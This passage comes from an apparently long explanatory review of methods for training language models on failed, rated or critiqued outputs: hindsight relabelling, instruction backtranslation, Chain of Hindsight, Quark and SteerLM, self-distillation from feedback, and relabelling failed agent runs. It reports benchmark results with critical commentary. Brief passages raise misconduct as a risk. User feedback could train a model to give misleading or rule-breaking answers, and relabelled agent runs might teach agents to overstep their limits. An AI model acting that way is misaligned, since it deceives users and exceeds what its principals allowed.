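where a prompt consists of a question and an instruction. Suppose a batch contains the fruit question under both instructions. At first the model ignores the difference and gives "9" a probability of 0.40 under each, so the loss for "9" is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If the probability rises to 0.60 under the wrong-answer instruction and falls to 0.20 under the other, the loss is −log 0.75, or 0.29. The wrong answer has now taught the model something about correct ones. When the other prompts in the batch contain different questions, the term mainly ties the answer to its own question.

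The entropy term keeps the model from settling on one answer too early, which would leave nothing new to relabel. It adds p × log p, summed over the possible outputs, to the loss with a weight of 0.001. For two outputs, the sum is −0.69 at probabilities of 0.5 each and −0.33 at 0.9 and 0.1, so the loss is lower when the model spreads its probability. Zhang and colleagues also used label smoothing, which sets the target probability for each demonstrated token to about 0.8 instead of 1.

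HIR can also relabel from the middle of an answer. It picks a random position, moves everything before it into the input, and chooses the instruction to match the rest. Suppose the model wrote, "There are 6 fruits and 3 instruments. The answer is 9." Relabelling the whole text teaches the model to write the first sentence, which is correct, when asked for a wrong answer. If HIR splits the text after that sentence, only the second sentence is a training target.

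In the experiments, the script checked only the final answer, so every piece of an attempt received the same label. Relabelling from the middle therefore gave the later tokens more training but did not show where the reasoning went wrong. A person or a more detailed checker could check each sentence separately.

### The BigBench experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested HIR on 12 tasks from BigBench, a large collection of tests for language models. They used 80% of each task's questions for training and 20% for testing, and trained a separate model for each task. The main model was FLAN-T5-large, a Google model from 2022 with fewer than a billion parameters. They compared HIR with filtering, with SFT on the correct answers, and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table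 gives accuracy in per cent:

| Task | Before training | PPO | Filtering | SFT | HIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking 3 objects | 29.3 | 35.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Tracking 5 objects | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 17.0 | 61.2 |
| Tracking 7 objects | 6.6 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 13.4 | 42.6 |
| Logical deduction, 3 objects | 33.3 | 57.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 91.7 |
| Logical deduction, 5 objects | 44.0 | 44.0 | 54.0 | 61.0 | 67.0 |
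| Logical deduction, 7 objects | 49.3 | 43.0 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |
| Dates | 35.1 | 90.5 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Counting objects | 31.0 | 33.0 | 56.7 | 70.0 | 65.0 |
| Geometric shapes | 9.7 | 11.0 | 66.7 | 90.0 | 90.3 |
| Penguins in a table | 46.7 | 50.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| Coloured objects | 20.0 | 30.0 | 77.0 | 90.0 | 77.8 |
| Sorting words | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 24.7 | 3.4 |
| Average | 26.8 | 34.7 | 56.2 | 64.1 | 67.7 |
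| Average without tracking 5 and 7 | 29.9 | 39.5 | 64.9 | 73.9 | 70.8 |

HIR beat filtering on nine tasks, tied on two and lost on one. This comparison is the most informative because both methods used the same code and settings, and filtering simply dropped the wrong answers.

HIR's lead over SFT is much less secure. In the tracking tasks, people swap balls several times and the model must say who ends up with which ball. Guessing would score 20% with five options and 14% with seven, so neither SFT nor filtering learned anything useful on these two harder versions. Without them, SFT is about three points ahead of HIR, and HIR's lead over filtering falls from 11.5 points to 6.

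HIR's results on these two tasks are erratic. After HIR, the smaller FLAN-T5-base averaged 59.6% across the 12 tasks, well below the larger model. Yet it scored 68.3% with seven objects, where the larger model scored 42.6%, and only 36.8% with five. A smaller model doing best on the hardest version suggests that chance played a large part in whether a training run succeeded. Zhang and colleagues report one score per task, so the size of that effect is unknown.

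Word sorting shows another limit of HIR. The model was right about 1% of the time before training, so HIR had almost no correct answers to learn from and reached only 3.4% accuracy. SFT, which trained on the correct answers, reached 24.7%.

PPO was a weak baseline, so the 33-point gap shows little about reinforcement learning in general. Zhang and colleagues tried 16 combinations of settings on one task and used the best combination for every task. It updated only two of the network's layers, and they found the results unsatisfactory.

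They also removed parts of HIR one at a time:

| Version | Geometric shapes | Tracking 3 objects | Logical deduction, 3 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.3 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| No relabelling from the middle | 86.1 | 100.0 | 75.0 |
| No entropy term | 47.2 | 100.0 | 48.3 |
| No label smoothing | 84.7 | 100.0 | 23.3 |

The entropy term and label smoothing both discourage the model from becoming too certain, and removing either could lower the score by more than 40 points. The method is named after relabelling, but the table has no row for the contrastive loss, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of relabelling from that of making wrong answers less likely.

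Zhang and colleagues describe HIR as opening up a family of "reward-free" approaches. HIR is reward-free only in the sense that it trains no reward model, since its checker still returns 1 or 0. In this experiment the checker used the same answer key as SFT, so a developer with that key could run SFT instead. HIR is more useful where answers are easy to check and hard to write. The team also suggested turning a reward model's score into an instruction, such as a request for an answer that ranks at about 75% in the training data, but did not try it. Scores for correct answers also do not show whether HIR makes a model more honest or less harmful.

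### Other uses of wrong answers

Later experiments support the idea that filtering wastes information. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) compares two sets of 19,000 worked solutions to the same problems, one with only correct final answers and one with only wrong ones. SFT on the solutions with wrong answers, with no change to the instructions, produced a model that beat Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by about 32 points on the 2024 AIME. It trailed the model trained on correct solutions by 5 to 10 points. A long solution can contain sound steps and useful self-correction before it reaches a wrong answer, and labelling all of it "wrong" hides this.

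Filtering can also make answers less varied. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) splits reinforcement learning into rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones. Rewarding right answers alone raised the chance that a single attempt would succeed, but lowered the chance that at least one of many would. Penalising wrong answers alone raised both chances, for up to 256 attempts, and often matched PPO.

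A supervised method can get a similar effect without a second instruction. *NFT* (2025) uses the fact that a model's answers are a mixture of right and wrong ones:

P(y) = s × P(y | right) + (1 − s) × P(y | wrong)

where s is the success rate. In the fruit example, s is 0.25 and P(9) is 0.40. If the model of right answers gives "9" a probability of 0.10, the formula gives it (0.40 − 0.025) / 0.75 = 0.50 among wrong answers. Raising the second figure to 0.53 requires lowering the first to zero. Training on wrong answers therefore improves the model of right answers directly, whereas HIR depends on the contrastive loss or on what the network happens to share between two prompts.

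### Making the new instruction more specific

"Generate a wrong answer" is vague, since it fits six of the options on a seven-option question. Hindsight experience replay was more precise because it replaced the target with the exact place where the box stopped. Some arithmetic tasks allow the same precision. Suppose a model must combine 3, 4 and 5 to make 23 and writes 3 × 4 + 5, which is 17. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) describes changing the target in the prompt to the number the model reached, so the attempt becomes a correct solution to a different problem. The checker then only has to evaluate the expression.

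Most requests have no single number to replace, but many consist of separate requirements. In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) delete the requirements that the answer missed from the instruction. For example, a user might ask for a product description that is in capital letters, is under 50 words and mentions the price. If the answer runs to 70 words but meets the other requirements, the new instruction omits the word limit. The researchers use fixed rules to check requirements such as length, and another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to judge requirements such as style.

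The method, Hindsight instruction Replay, uses reinforcement learning instead of SFT. The model writes six answers to each request, and an answer gets a reward of 1 only if it meets every requirement. The algorithm then picks two failed answers, favouring varied ones early in training and nearly complete ones later. Each gets a reward of 1 under the shortened instruction and keeps its reward of 0 under the original. The model trains on both versions, which differ only in the missing requirement. This is a more exact version of HIR's contrast between "correct" and "wrong".

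The table shows the percentage of requests for which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met every requirement on three tests of instruction following:

| Method | IFEval | IFBench | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.6 | 26.2 | 57.5 |
| SFT on answers by GPT-5 | 75.6 | 27.9 | 53.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for each requirement met | 77.3 | 31.6 | 60.8 |
| Replay of randomly chosen failures | 79.5 | 33.7 | 63.3 |
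| Full replay method | 81.0 | 35.8 | 64.2 |

Replaying randomly chosen failures accounts for at least half of the gain over ordinary reinforcement learning, so most of the benefit does not depend on the selection rule. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge changed little. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the judge in both training and testing, so part of the gain may reflect that model's scoring biases. Deleting unmet requirements also can't teach the model a requirement it never meets, because no shortened instruction would contain it.

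A developer can instead add requirements to the instruction. *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models* (2024) starts with an existing instruction and answer and writes extra constraints that the answer already satisfies. For example, if the answer has three paragraphs, a request for three paragraphs can be added to the instruction, and the pair then demonstrates how to follow that request.

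### Writing an instruction for existing text

If the instruction can be written last, the answer does not have to come from the model at all. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, started with human-written web pages and generated an instruction for each passage. The name comes from machine translation, where researchers take a sentence written in the target language and have a model produce a source sentence for it. The procedure has four steps:

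1. Collect 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and answers. Fine-tune one copy of LLaMA, Meta's open-weight model, to predict answers from instructions, and another to predict instructions from answers.
2. Cut web pages into passages and use the second copy to write an instruction for each. The team produced 502,133 pairs in this way.
3. Ask the first copy to rate each pair on a five-point scale, and keep the best.
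4. Fine-tune LLaMA on the selected pairs together with the original 3,200. Use the improved model to rate all the pairs again, then repeat the training.

The final selection contained 41,821 pairs, about 8% of the total. The rating serves the same purpose as the answer key in HIR. Adding more web data improved the model's ability to follow instructions only when the pairs were selected by rating.

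GPT-4 judged the resulting model, Humpback, against OpenAI's older text-davinci-003. The 65-billion-parameter version of Humpback won 83.7% of the comparisons. Guanaco, trained on 9,000 human-written examples from the same source as the 3,200, won 71.8%, and LIMA, trained on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, won 62.7%. Selected web data alone did no better than the same amount of human-written data, so the gain came from combining them. Humpback had trouble with requests for unusual formats, which few web pages contain.

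The evidence on safety is limited. Li, Yu and colleagues tried 30 sensitive prompts and found that Humpback tended to respond cautiously or refuse, although its training data included no examples designed for this. They also tested how well it recognised biased statements, and it scored 60.3%, compared with 50.0% for LLaMA. They warn that a model that recognises bias will not necessarily write less biased answers.

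### Later versions of backtranslation

Web pages are rarely written as replies, so Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, had Llama-2-70B-chat rewrite each passage to suit its new instruction. They fine-tuned Llama-2-70B on 51,200 pairs and compared it with text-davinci-003 in the same way. The model won 87.4% of comparisons when trained with selection alone, 90.5% with rewriting alone and 91.7% with both.

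Rewriting also beat having the chat model answer the instructions without the web text, by 90.2% to 87.6% on half as many pairs, so the web text itself helped. But Llama-2-70B-chat had already been through preference training, so part of the improvement may come from human preferences passed to the new model through the rewritten answers.

*CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) works without the human-written starting set. It treats paragraphs of raw text that contain a question mark as questions and all other paragraphs as answers. One model writes answers to the questions, and a second learns to recover each original question from its answer. The second model then writes questions for the answer paragraphs, and the first learns to recover each original paragraph from its question.

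They tested Llama-3.1-8B on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The table gives average scores for models trained on four sources of text, with the best result for backtranslation from a human-written starting set:

| Training text | Before training | Backtranslation | CYCLE-INSTRUCT with filtering | SFT on complete pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST-1 (conversations) | 47.1 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 51.7 |
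| WikiHow (articles) | 47.1 | 49.6 | 51.1 | 51.0 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 (instructions) | 47.1 | 50.8 | 54.2 | 55.0 |
| Dolly (instructions) | 47.1 | 48.0 | 51.0 | 53.5 |

The method beat ordinary backtranslation on all four datasets. It matched SFT on conversations and articles, where GPT-4o mini had written the missing half of each pair for SFT, but did worse than SFT on the two instruction datasets. Shen and colleagues attribute the result on Dolly to the instructions that backtranslation produces, which match the answer's topic but tend to be generic and lose the details of the original task. A model trained on such data gets little practice in following precise requests.

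One remedy is to generate more detailed instructions. The prompt in *HSS-Synth* (2026), a method for texts in the humanities and social sciences, requires each instruction to specify the genre, main argument, essential evidence, structure and approximate length. It also forbids any mention of the source text, since a user's request would not refer to a document that does not yet exist.

In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) take the wording of instructions from real users instead. They turned about 18 million queries from chat logs, forums and search engines into templates with gaps. For each web document, their system finds suitable templates, fills the gaps, and copies at least 80% of the answer from the document. A small judge model scores each instruction-answer pair from 1 to 5 and keeps those that score at least 4. This produced more than a billion pairs, enough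 to replace ordinary pretraining text.

The team trained models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on equal numbers of tokens. On MixEval, a mixture of question-answering tests, models trained on the instruction data scored 31.7%, against 17.8% for models trained on the original documents, with 23 billion tokens, and 33.0% against 24.0% with 300 billion. These gaps partly reflect familiarity with the format, because a model trained only on documents has seen few examples of questions being answered. A fairer comparison is with a model trained on question-and-answer pairs that another system had generated from the same documents, which scored 27.1% with 300 billion tokens.

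Patel and colleagues did not test for harmful behaviour. They removed harmful queries before making the templates, which keeps dangerous requests out of the data but also leaves few chances to demonstrate refusals. Ordinary web pages would be a poor source of refusals anyway, so a developer who relies on backtranslation has to get them elsewhere.

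## How can human ratings be written into the training text?

A developer can put a label such as "good" or "bad" in the prompt, train on every answer with its label, and then ask for a good answer when using the model. Chain of Hindsight (CoH) extends this by putting a worse and a better answer to the same question in one training text. In its developers' tests, people preferred CoH's answers to those from RLHF, but in another team's comparison, CoH ranked below both RLHF and SFT.

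Methods from 2026 compare a model's token probabilities with and without feedback in the prompt, and use the difference to train the model to respond without feedback as it would with it. They work well on programming problems. They also improve instruction following when the feedback comes from real users' messages, but the benchmarks in that experiment do not test safety.

### Conditional fine-tuning

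HIR needed an answer key to choose between its two instructions. If people rate the answers instead, the same approach also works for tasks with no single correct answer, such as summarising a post. Researchers call this conditional fine-tuning. Its loss is the SFT loss with a label added to the prompt:

L(π) = − average of log π(y | x, label) over all rated answers

Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often, and raters call A good 80% of the time and B good 20% of the time. Out of 100 answers, 40 As and 10 Bs get the label "good", so a model that fits the labelled data perfectly gives A 80% of the time when asked for a good answer. SFT on those 50 good answers alone would give the same result. As with HIR, the bad answers can help only if what the network learns from them under the "bad" prompt carries over to the "good" prompt.

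### How Chain of Hindsight builds a training sequence

Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2024), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, start with pairs of answers that people have compared. A script picks a phrase template at random and fills in both answers. With invented answers, a full sequence might read:

> How do you explain neural networks to a child? A bad answer is: Neural networks are used to approximate functions. A good answer is: A neural network is like a robot brain that learns by looking at lots of examples.

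The loss is the SFT loss with a mask on some tokens:

loss = − sum over tokens of m_t × log π(token t | all earlier tokens)

The mask m_t is 1 for answer tokens and 0 for tokens in the question or the feedback phrases. Without it, the model would also learn to write the feedback phrases, and might follow a good answer with "A bad answer is" and then a bad answer.

Liu and colleagues' formula for the loss covers both answers, but their account of training averages the loss over the last answer only. The difference matters because in use the model sees a question and a request for a good answer, with no bad answer before it. Templates that put the good answer first train the model for this, but only if the first answer counts towards the loss. Three of the printed templates also have reversed labels, such as "bad" before the preferred answer. If the training data had the same error, some sequences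 taught the model the opposite of what the raters said.

The two answers in a pair are often similar, so a model could predict much of the second by copying the first. To discourage this, the team hid a random 0% to 5% of the earlier tokens during training. This hides at most about five tokens in a 100-token answer, so the model could still copy most of it.

The last part of the method is a pretraining term. The model keeps training on ordinary text from the Pile, a large public collection, alongside the rated answers, so that it doesn't lose general language ability. Liu and colleagues added the same term to their baselines.

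### What the raters preferred

The training data combined three sets of human comparisons: answers to questions from WebGPT, chatbot dialogues from Anthropic-HH, and summaries of online posts. The base models were GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and OPT, a family of models from Meta. Liu and colleagues hired 75 people to compare outputs in pairs. The raters judged summaries on accuracy, coherence and coverage, and dialogues on helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives the average results in per cent:

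| CoH compared with | Summaries: CoH wins | Tie | CoH loses | Dialogue: CoH wins | Tie | CoH loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.5 | 22.6 | 19.9 | 49.5 | 35.3 | 15.2 |
| SFT | 44.0 | 27.9 | 28.2 | 39.4 | 41.5 | 19.1 |
| SFT with a penalty on bad answers | 61.7 | 17.0 | 21.4 | 56.0 | 30.0 | 13.9 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 42.3 | 28.2 | 29.6 | 36.8 | 41.0 | 22.1 |
| RLHF | 45.3 | 24.0 | 30.8 | 36.9 | 39.8 | 23.4 |

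The comparison with conditional fine-tuning is the best test of the chain itself, because both methods train on labelled good and bad answers. CoH won 59% of those comparisons on summaries, excluding ties. The wording of the feedback mattered much less. When Liu and colleagues replaced the varied phrases with plain binary labels, raters saw no difference in 74% of comparisons, preferred the varied version in 15.1%, and preferred the binary version in 10.6%.

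CoH's lead over RLHF on summaries was smallest for accuracy (38.7% to 31.8%) and largest for coverage (49.2% to 28.9%). Length may explain part of the coverage result, since a longer summary can include more of the post. The paper does not compare the lengths of the two models' summaries, but several of its sample CoH summaries are longer than those of the base GPT-J.

CoH did slightly worse than SFT on small models but overtook it as models grew. It did not harm general ability, as GPT-J averaged 39.4% on a set of standard language tests before CoH training and 40.0% after it. The CoH model could also improve a summary when asked for a better one, which the RLHF model could not. This fits the training format, in which a request for a better answer often follows a worse one.

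### What the dialogue test can show

Liu and colleagues took recorded conversations that people had rated well and replaced each of the chatbot's replies with one from the model under test, rather than having raters talk to the models. They kept the user's messages, which may not fit the new replies. Suppose a user asked for a dinner recipe, the original chatbot asked whether they ate meat, and the user said no. If the new model gives a recipe for beef stew straight away, the recorded "no" makes little sense as a reply.

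The test can therefore measure whether raters like individual replies in a plausible context, but not whether a model recovers from a misunderstanding or how it responds when a user pushes back after a refusal. Because the conversations had already gone well, they may also contain few of the exchanges in which chatbots do harm.

Liu and colleagues also tested how often each model could identify the preferred dialogue in a pair. CoH was the most accurate, but a model can recognise good answers without being able to write them, as Razin and colleagues showed in an experiment with routes through a network.

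### Were the baselines strong enough?

On summaries, CoH led RLHF by 14.5 points and SFT by 15.8 points, so RLHF seems to have added very little to SFT. Liu and colleagues say they tuned their PPO baseline for the best possible results but do not give its settings. They also did not compare CoH with DPO.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, did make that comparison, as part of testing their own method. They trained LLaMA-7B on Anthropic-HH and scored the answers with a reward model that they had not used in training. Higher scores are better:

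| Method | All prompts | Harmlessness prompts | All prompts, with ChatGPT answers added to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.94 | 51.16 | – |
| CoH | 45.00 | 45.47 | 55.58 |
| SFT on the best answer | 48.83 | 55.96 | 63.83 |
| RLHF | 48.93 | 55.05 | 58.65 |
| DPO | 52.75 | 54.43 | 64.10 |

This reverses Liu and colleagues' ranking. On prompts that test harmlessness, CoH scored below the untrained model. CoH's answers had the most word overlap with the reference answers, so it had learned to imitate the data closely without earning a high reward.

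The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Song and colleagues used a reward model as the judge, a different base model and only one of the three datasets, and they had little reason to tune CoH well. Their RLHF baseline also barely beat SFT, so it may have been weak too. Still, a method that "substantially" beats SFT should not do worse than SFT when another team trains it on similar data. Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CLHA*, report the same ranking, but their scores for CoH, SFT and RLHF are identical to Song and colleagues', so they are not a second test.

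### Finer labels: Quark and SteerLM

Conditioning on ratings is older than CoH. It adapts Decision Transformer, a 2021 method for games and robot control that puts the total reward of a past attempt in the model's input and later asks for a high one. *Quark* (2022) applied the idea to unwanted text, such as toxic language and endless repetition. It works in rounds:

1. The model writes several continuations of each prompt, and a reward function scores them.
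2. The algorithm sorts them by score into equal groups, for example five, and gives each group its own special token.
3. The model trains on each continuation with its group's token in the prompt. A KL penalty keeps it near the original model.
4. The model writes new continuations with the token for the best group, and the next round begins.

Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, replaced the tokens with words. Their method, ALT, uses phrases such as "very toxic" and "nontoxic", whose meaning the model already knows from pretraining. They tested GPT-2 on prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, with 25 continuations per prompt. The table gives the average toxicity of the worst continuation, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation:

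| Method | Worst continuation | Prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.527 | 52.0% |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% |
| Quark, original scores | 0.196 | 3.5% |
| Quark, scored again | 0.148 | 1.8% |
| ALT | 0.082 | 0.4% |

Abadal Lloret and colleagues report that ALT reduces toxicity by 62% compared with PPO, but the PPO figure comes from an earlier version of the scoring service. When they ran Quark's model through the current version, its toxicity score fell by a quarter. ALT's reduction compared with Quark's new score is 45%. Automatic toxicity scores measure only a narrow part of alignment, because they don't detect politely worded harm.

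The same team trained GPT-J to summarise posts, using five labels from "Excellent" to "Horrible". GPT-4 preferred ALT's summaries to PPO's 50% of the time, but Quark's to PPO's only 36% of the time, so meaningful labels seem to work better than Quark's arbitrary tokens. ALT matched PPO with about a sixth as many training prompts. The reward model, however, scored Quark above PPO (3.52 to 3.38). PPO's summaries were more than a third longer than Quark's, which may have influenced GPT-4.

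SteerLM (2023) replaces the single rating with several attributes, so that a user can ask for an answer that is very helpful but not wordy. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes how to apply it to Llama 2. A 13-billion-parameter model learns from human ratings to predict nine attributes, then does most of the labelling. A 70-billion-parameter model trains on the labelled answers, with the attribute values in the prompt. When the trained model is used, the prompt contains the values the user wants.

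According to *HelpSteer2* (2024), the original SteerLM method does nothing to ensure that an answer has the attributes requested in the prompt. SteerLM 2.0 therefore samples several answers from the trained model and uses a KL loss to move the model towards those that a reward model rates as matching the request. *Steerable by Design* (2026) still uses the original format as a baseline, fine-tuning a small model on about 361,000 conversations with SteerLM-style lists of attributes.

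### Written critiques instead of labels

A number or label leaves out the reasons for a rating. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one critique calls an answer correct but redundant and another calls a different answer compact but full of typos. A reward model might score both answers 0.8.

Luo and colleagues' feedback-conditional policy puts the whole critique in the prompt. A model writes answers, a person or another model criticises them, and the first model trains to reproduce each answer from the instruction and the critique. It then writes new answers to prompts that contain praise, such as a statement that the code is correct and efficient. It receives critiques of these answers and trains again. In theory, conditioning on praise makes answers more likely in proportion to how often they would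 earn it. Luo and colleagues report that the method matches or beats both SFT on filtered answers and GRPO in pilot experiments.

Abadal Lloret and colleagues had less success with free-form critiques. When GPT-3.5 wrote its feedback in its own words, the resulting summaries beat the SFT model's 51% of the time and PPO's 33% of the time. One possible reason is that a label such as "Good" appears thousands of times in training, while a detailed critique may appear only once. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a model trained to follow critiques may also follow incorrect ones.

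### Self-distillation from feedback

Conditional methods raise the probability of every answer under its own label, including the bad ones. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, instead use feedback to find the tokens in an answer that should become less likely. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), resembles SDFT, but the teacher sees feedback on the student's attempt instead of a demonstration. After the student answers question x with y, a program or a judge returns feedback f, such as an error message. The teacher does not write a new answer. With f in its prompt, it calculates a probability for each token of y, and training moves the student's probabilities towards these. The signal for each token has the same form as SDFT's reward:

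A_t = log π(y_t | x, f, earlier tokens) − log π(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

Suppose the model writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is that the list should not include n. If the student gives the "+ 1" in range(1, n + 1) a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the signal there is log (0.1 / 0.9), or −2.2. The rest of the code gets a signal close to zero. GRPO would give every token in the function the same negative signal, or no signal if every attempt at the question had failed.

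On 131 recent competition problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO needed a quarter as many attempts to reach GRPO's final accuracy. The kind of feedback also mattered:

| What the teacher sees besides the question | Student's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Program output, such as an error message | 39.9 |
| A correct solution from another of the student's attempts | 42.6 |
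| Both | 48.3 |
| Both, and the student's original attempt | 44.5 |

Showing the teacher the original attempt made the teacher more likely to agree with that attempt, so the student explored less. The method also needs a teacher that changes slowly. When the teacher was the latest version of the student, training eventually broke down and accuracy peaked at 36.1%, compared with 50.6% for a teacher held close to the starting model.

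SDPO can work even when the teacher cannot solve the problem. On most of the hardest problems, the teacher's initial accuracy was zero, even with feedback. On nine very hard problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53% of the time, compared with 42% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model. This fits Swamy and colleagues' argument that checking an answer can be easier than writing one. However, a model too weak to use feedback gains less, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

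These results measure task success. Training on code lowered Qwen3-8B's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, from 83.9% to 83.2%. Its creative writing score, judged by another model, fell from 13.7% to 11.1%. GRPO lowered both scores slightly more. Hübotter and colleagues leave open whether the method can improve alignment on tasks where no program can check the answer.

Other designs use the teacher differently. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model writes a second attempt after reading a critique, then learns to produce answers of that quality on its first attempt. Hübotter and colleagues tried a simpler version, SFT on the teacher's successful answers, and reached 42.7% on LiveCodeBench. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) also trains the model to predict the response to its actions, and again measures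 task success, here on customer service and app tasks. Training on these predictions alone made the model worse at the tasks, so it still needed self-distillation.

### Learning from what users write next

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applies SDPO to ordinary conversations, using the user's next message as the feedback. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains, the teacher gives the extra words a lower probability. If the user instead asks something unrelated, such as 27 × 4, the teacher's probabilities hardly change, so the model learns almost nothing from the exchange.

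The team trained four models on 14,000 real conversations, which they chose from a collection filtered for signs of feedback. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval 2, uses an AI judge, here on difficult requests in mathematics and coding. The table gives scores in per cent before and after training:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
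| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B after SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

AlpacaEval 2 measures one aspect of alignment, judged preference, and IFEval measures another, instruction following. Apart from one large gain in judged preference, the improvements are small. The gains do not come from imitating the recorded answers, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, since SFT on those answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval 2 score from 37.9% to 18.9%. Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval 2 with randomly chosen conversations instead of filtered ones, but only to 50.7%.

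The method can also adapt a model to one user. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, Qwen3-4B's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time. Qwen3-8B both played the user and judged the summaries, so the result shows fast adaptation to Qwen3-8B's version of that preference.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, the signal for a whole answer equals the user's reward for it minus a normalising term. That reward may conflict with what the developer wants. Users who respond well to misleading or rule-breaking answers would train the model to give more of them. The researchers warn that SDPO alone cannot distinguish such feedback from honest correction, and they suggest adding principles to the teacher's prompt to guide how it interprets what users write.

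## How are failed agent runs turned into successful demonstrations?

A language model reviews the finished run, identifies what the agent achieved, and writes an instruction to do exactly that. The new instruction and the old run together form an ordinary demonstration. Papers on two 2026 methods, Hindsight Supervised Learning (HSL) and AgentHER, report that training agents on such pairs yields gains of about 4 to 20 points over SFT alone. Both methods check whether the run fits the new instruction, but not whether the original user would have accepted what the agent did. Nobody seems to have tested whether training on these runs teaches agents to overstep their limits.

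### Why agents suit relabelling

At each step, an agent reads an observation, such as a web page, chooses an action and sees the result. Its trajectory is the full record of observations and actions in one attempt at a task. A 30-step run that fails its task may still have found a product or moved an object, and somebody could have asked for either result. Failed runs are also common. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) cites success rates of 14% to 20% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the web tasks of WebArena, and estimates that standard training pipelines discard 60% to 75% of the runs they collect.

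Reviewing a run is easier than carrying one out, because the reviewer can see what each action did, while the agent has to predict it. *Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used Llama-3.3-70B in both roles. The model completed 34% of household tasks in familiar rooms and 21% in new ones. When it reviewed another model's runs, it labelled 180 correctly out of the 200 runs that the researchers checked by hand.

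### Hindsight Supervised Learning

HSL is Li and colleagues' method. It runs alongside training on ordinary demonstrations, and each round has five steps:

1. The agent attempts 18 tasks from the training set.
2. A larger model reads each trajectory, tracks where the agent is and what it is carrying, and lists every goal the agent reached. Its prompt contains templates for the goals it may list, such as putting a clean object in a given place.
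3. For each goal, the algorithm keeps the trajectory up to the step that achieved it. It discards runs that achieved nothing.
4. The larger model marks each action as relevant or irrelevant to the new goal.
5. The results join a queue of 100 demonstrations, replacing the oldest. The agent trains on samples from the queue and on the original demonstrations.

In one run, the agent had to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet, but only got as far as putting a mug in the fridge. The run became a demonstration of putting a mug in the fridge. A successful run can also yield extra demonstrations if the agent completed other goals on the way.

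The agent was pursuing a different instruction, so some of its actions are useless for the new one. HSL keeps these actions in the history that the model sees but masks them in the loss, as Chain of Hindsight does with its feedback phrases. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes treating repeated steps the same way for an agent that operates apps through their screens, with the aim of teaching it to recover when it is stuck.

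The other technique makes the agent train more often on harder goals. If n of a demonstration's T actions are relevant, its sampling weight is

w = (n / T)^0.8 × n

| Relevant actions | All actions | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 15 | 10.0 |
| 12 | 30 | 5.8 |

The number of relevant actions is a rough guide to difficulty, but it can also favour slower runs. An agent that buys five items in five separate orders takes more steps than one that orders them together, so its run gets a higher weight if the reviewer marks every step as relevant. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no label cannot mark an action as relevant but inefficient.

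The HSL paper justifies both techniques with an upper bound on the distance between the agent and an optimal policy. One term in the bound is 2(T − 1) × δ, where δ measures how far the behaviour in the relabelled data is from optimal. Masking irrelevant actions is meant to reduce δ. But the distance can never exceed 1, and the multiplier is 78 for 40-step tasks, so the bound is uninformative unless δ is below about 0.013, and the case for HSL depends on its experiments.

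### What the HSL experiments found

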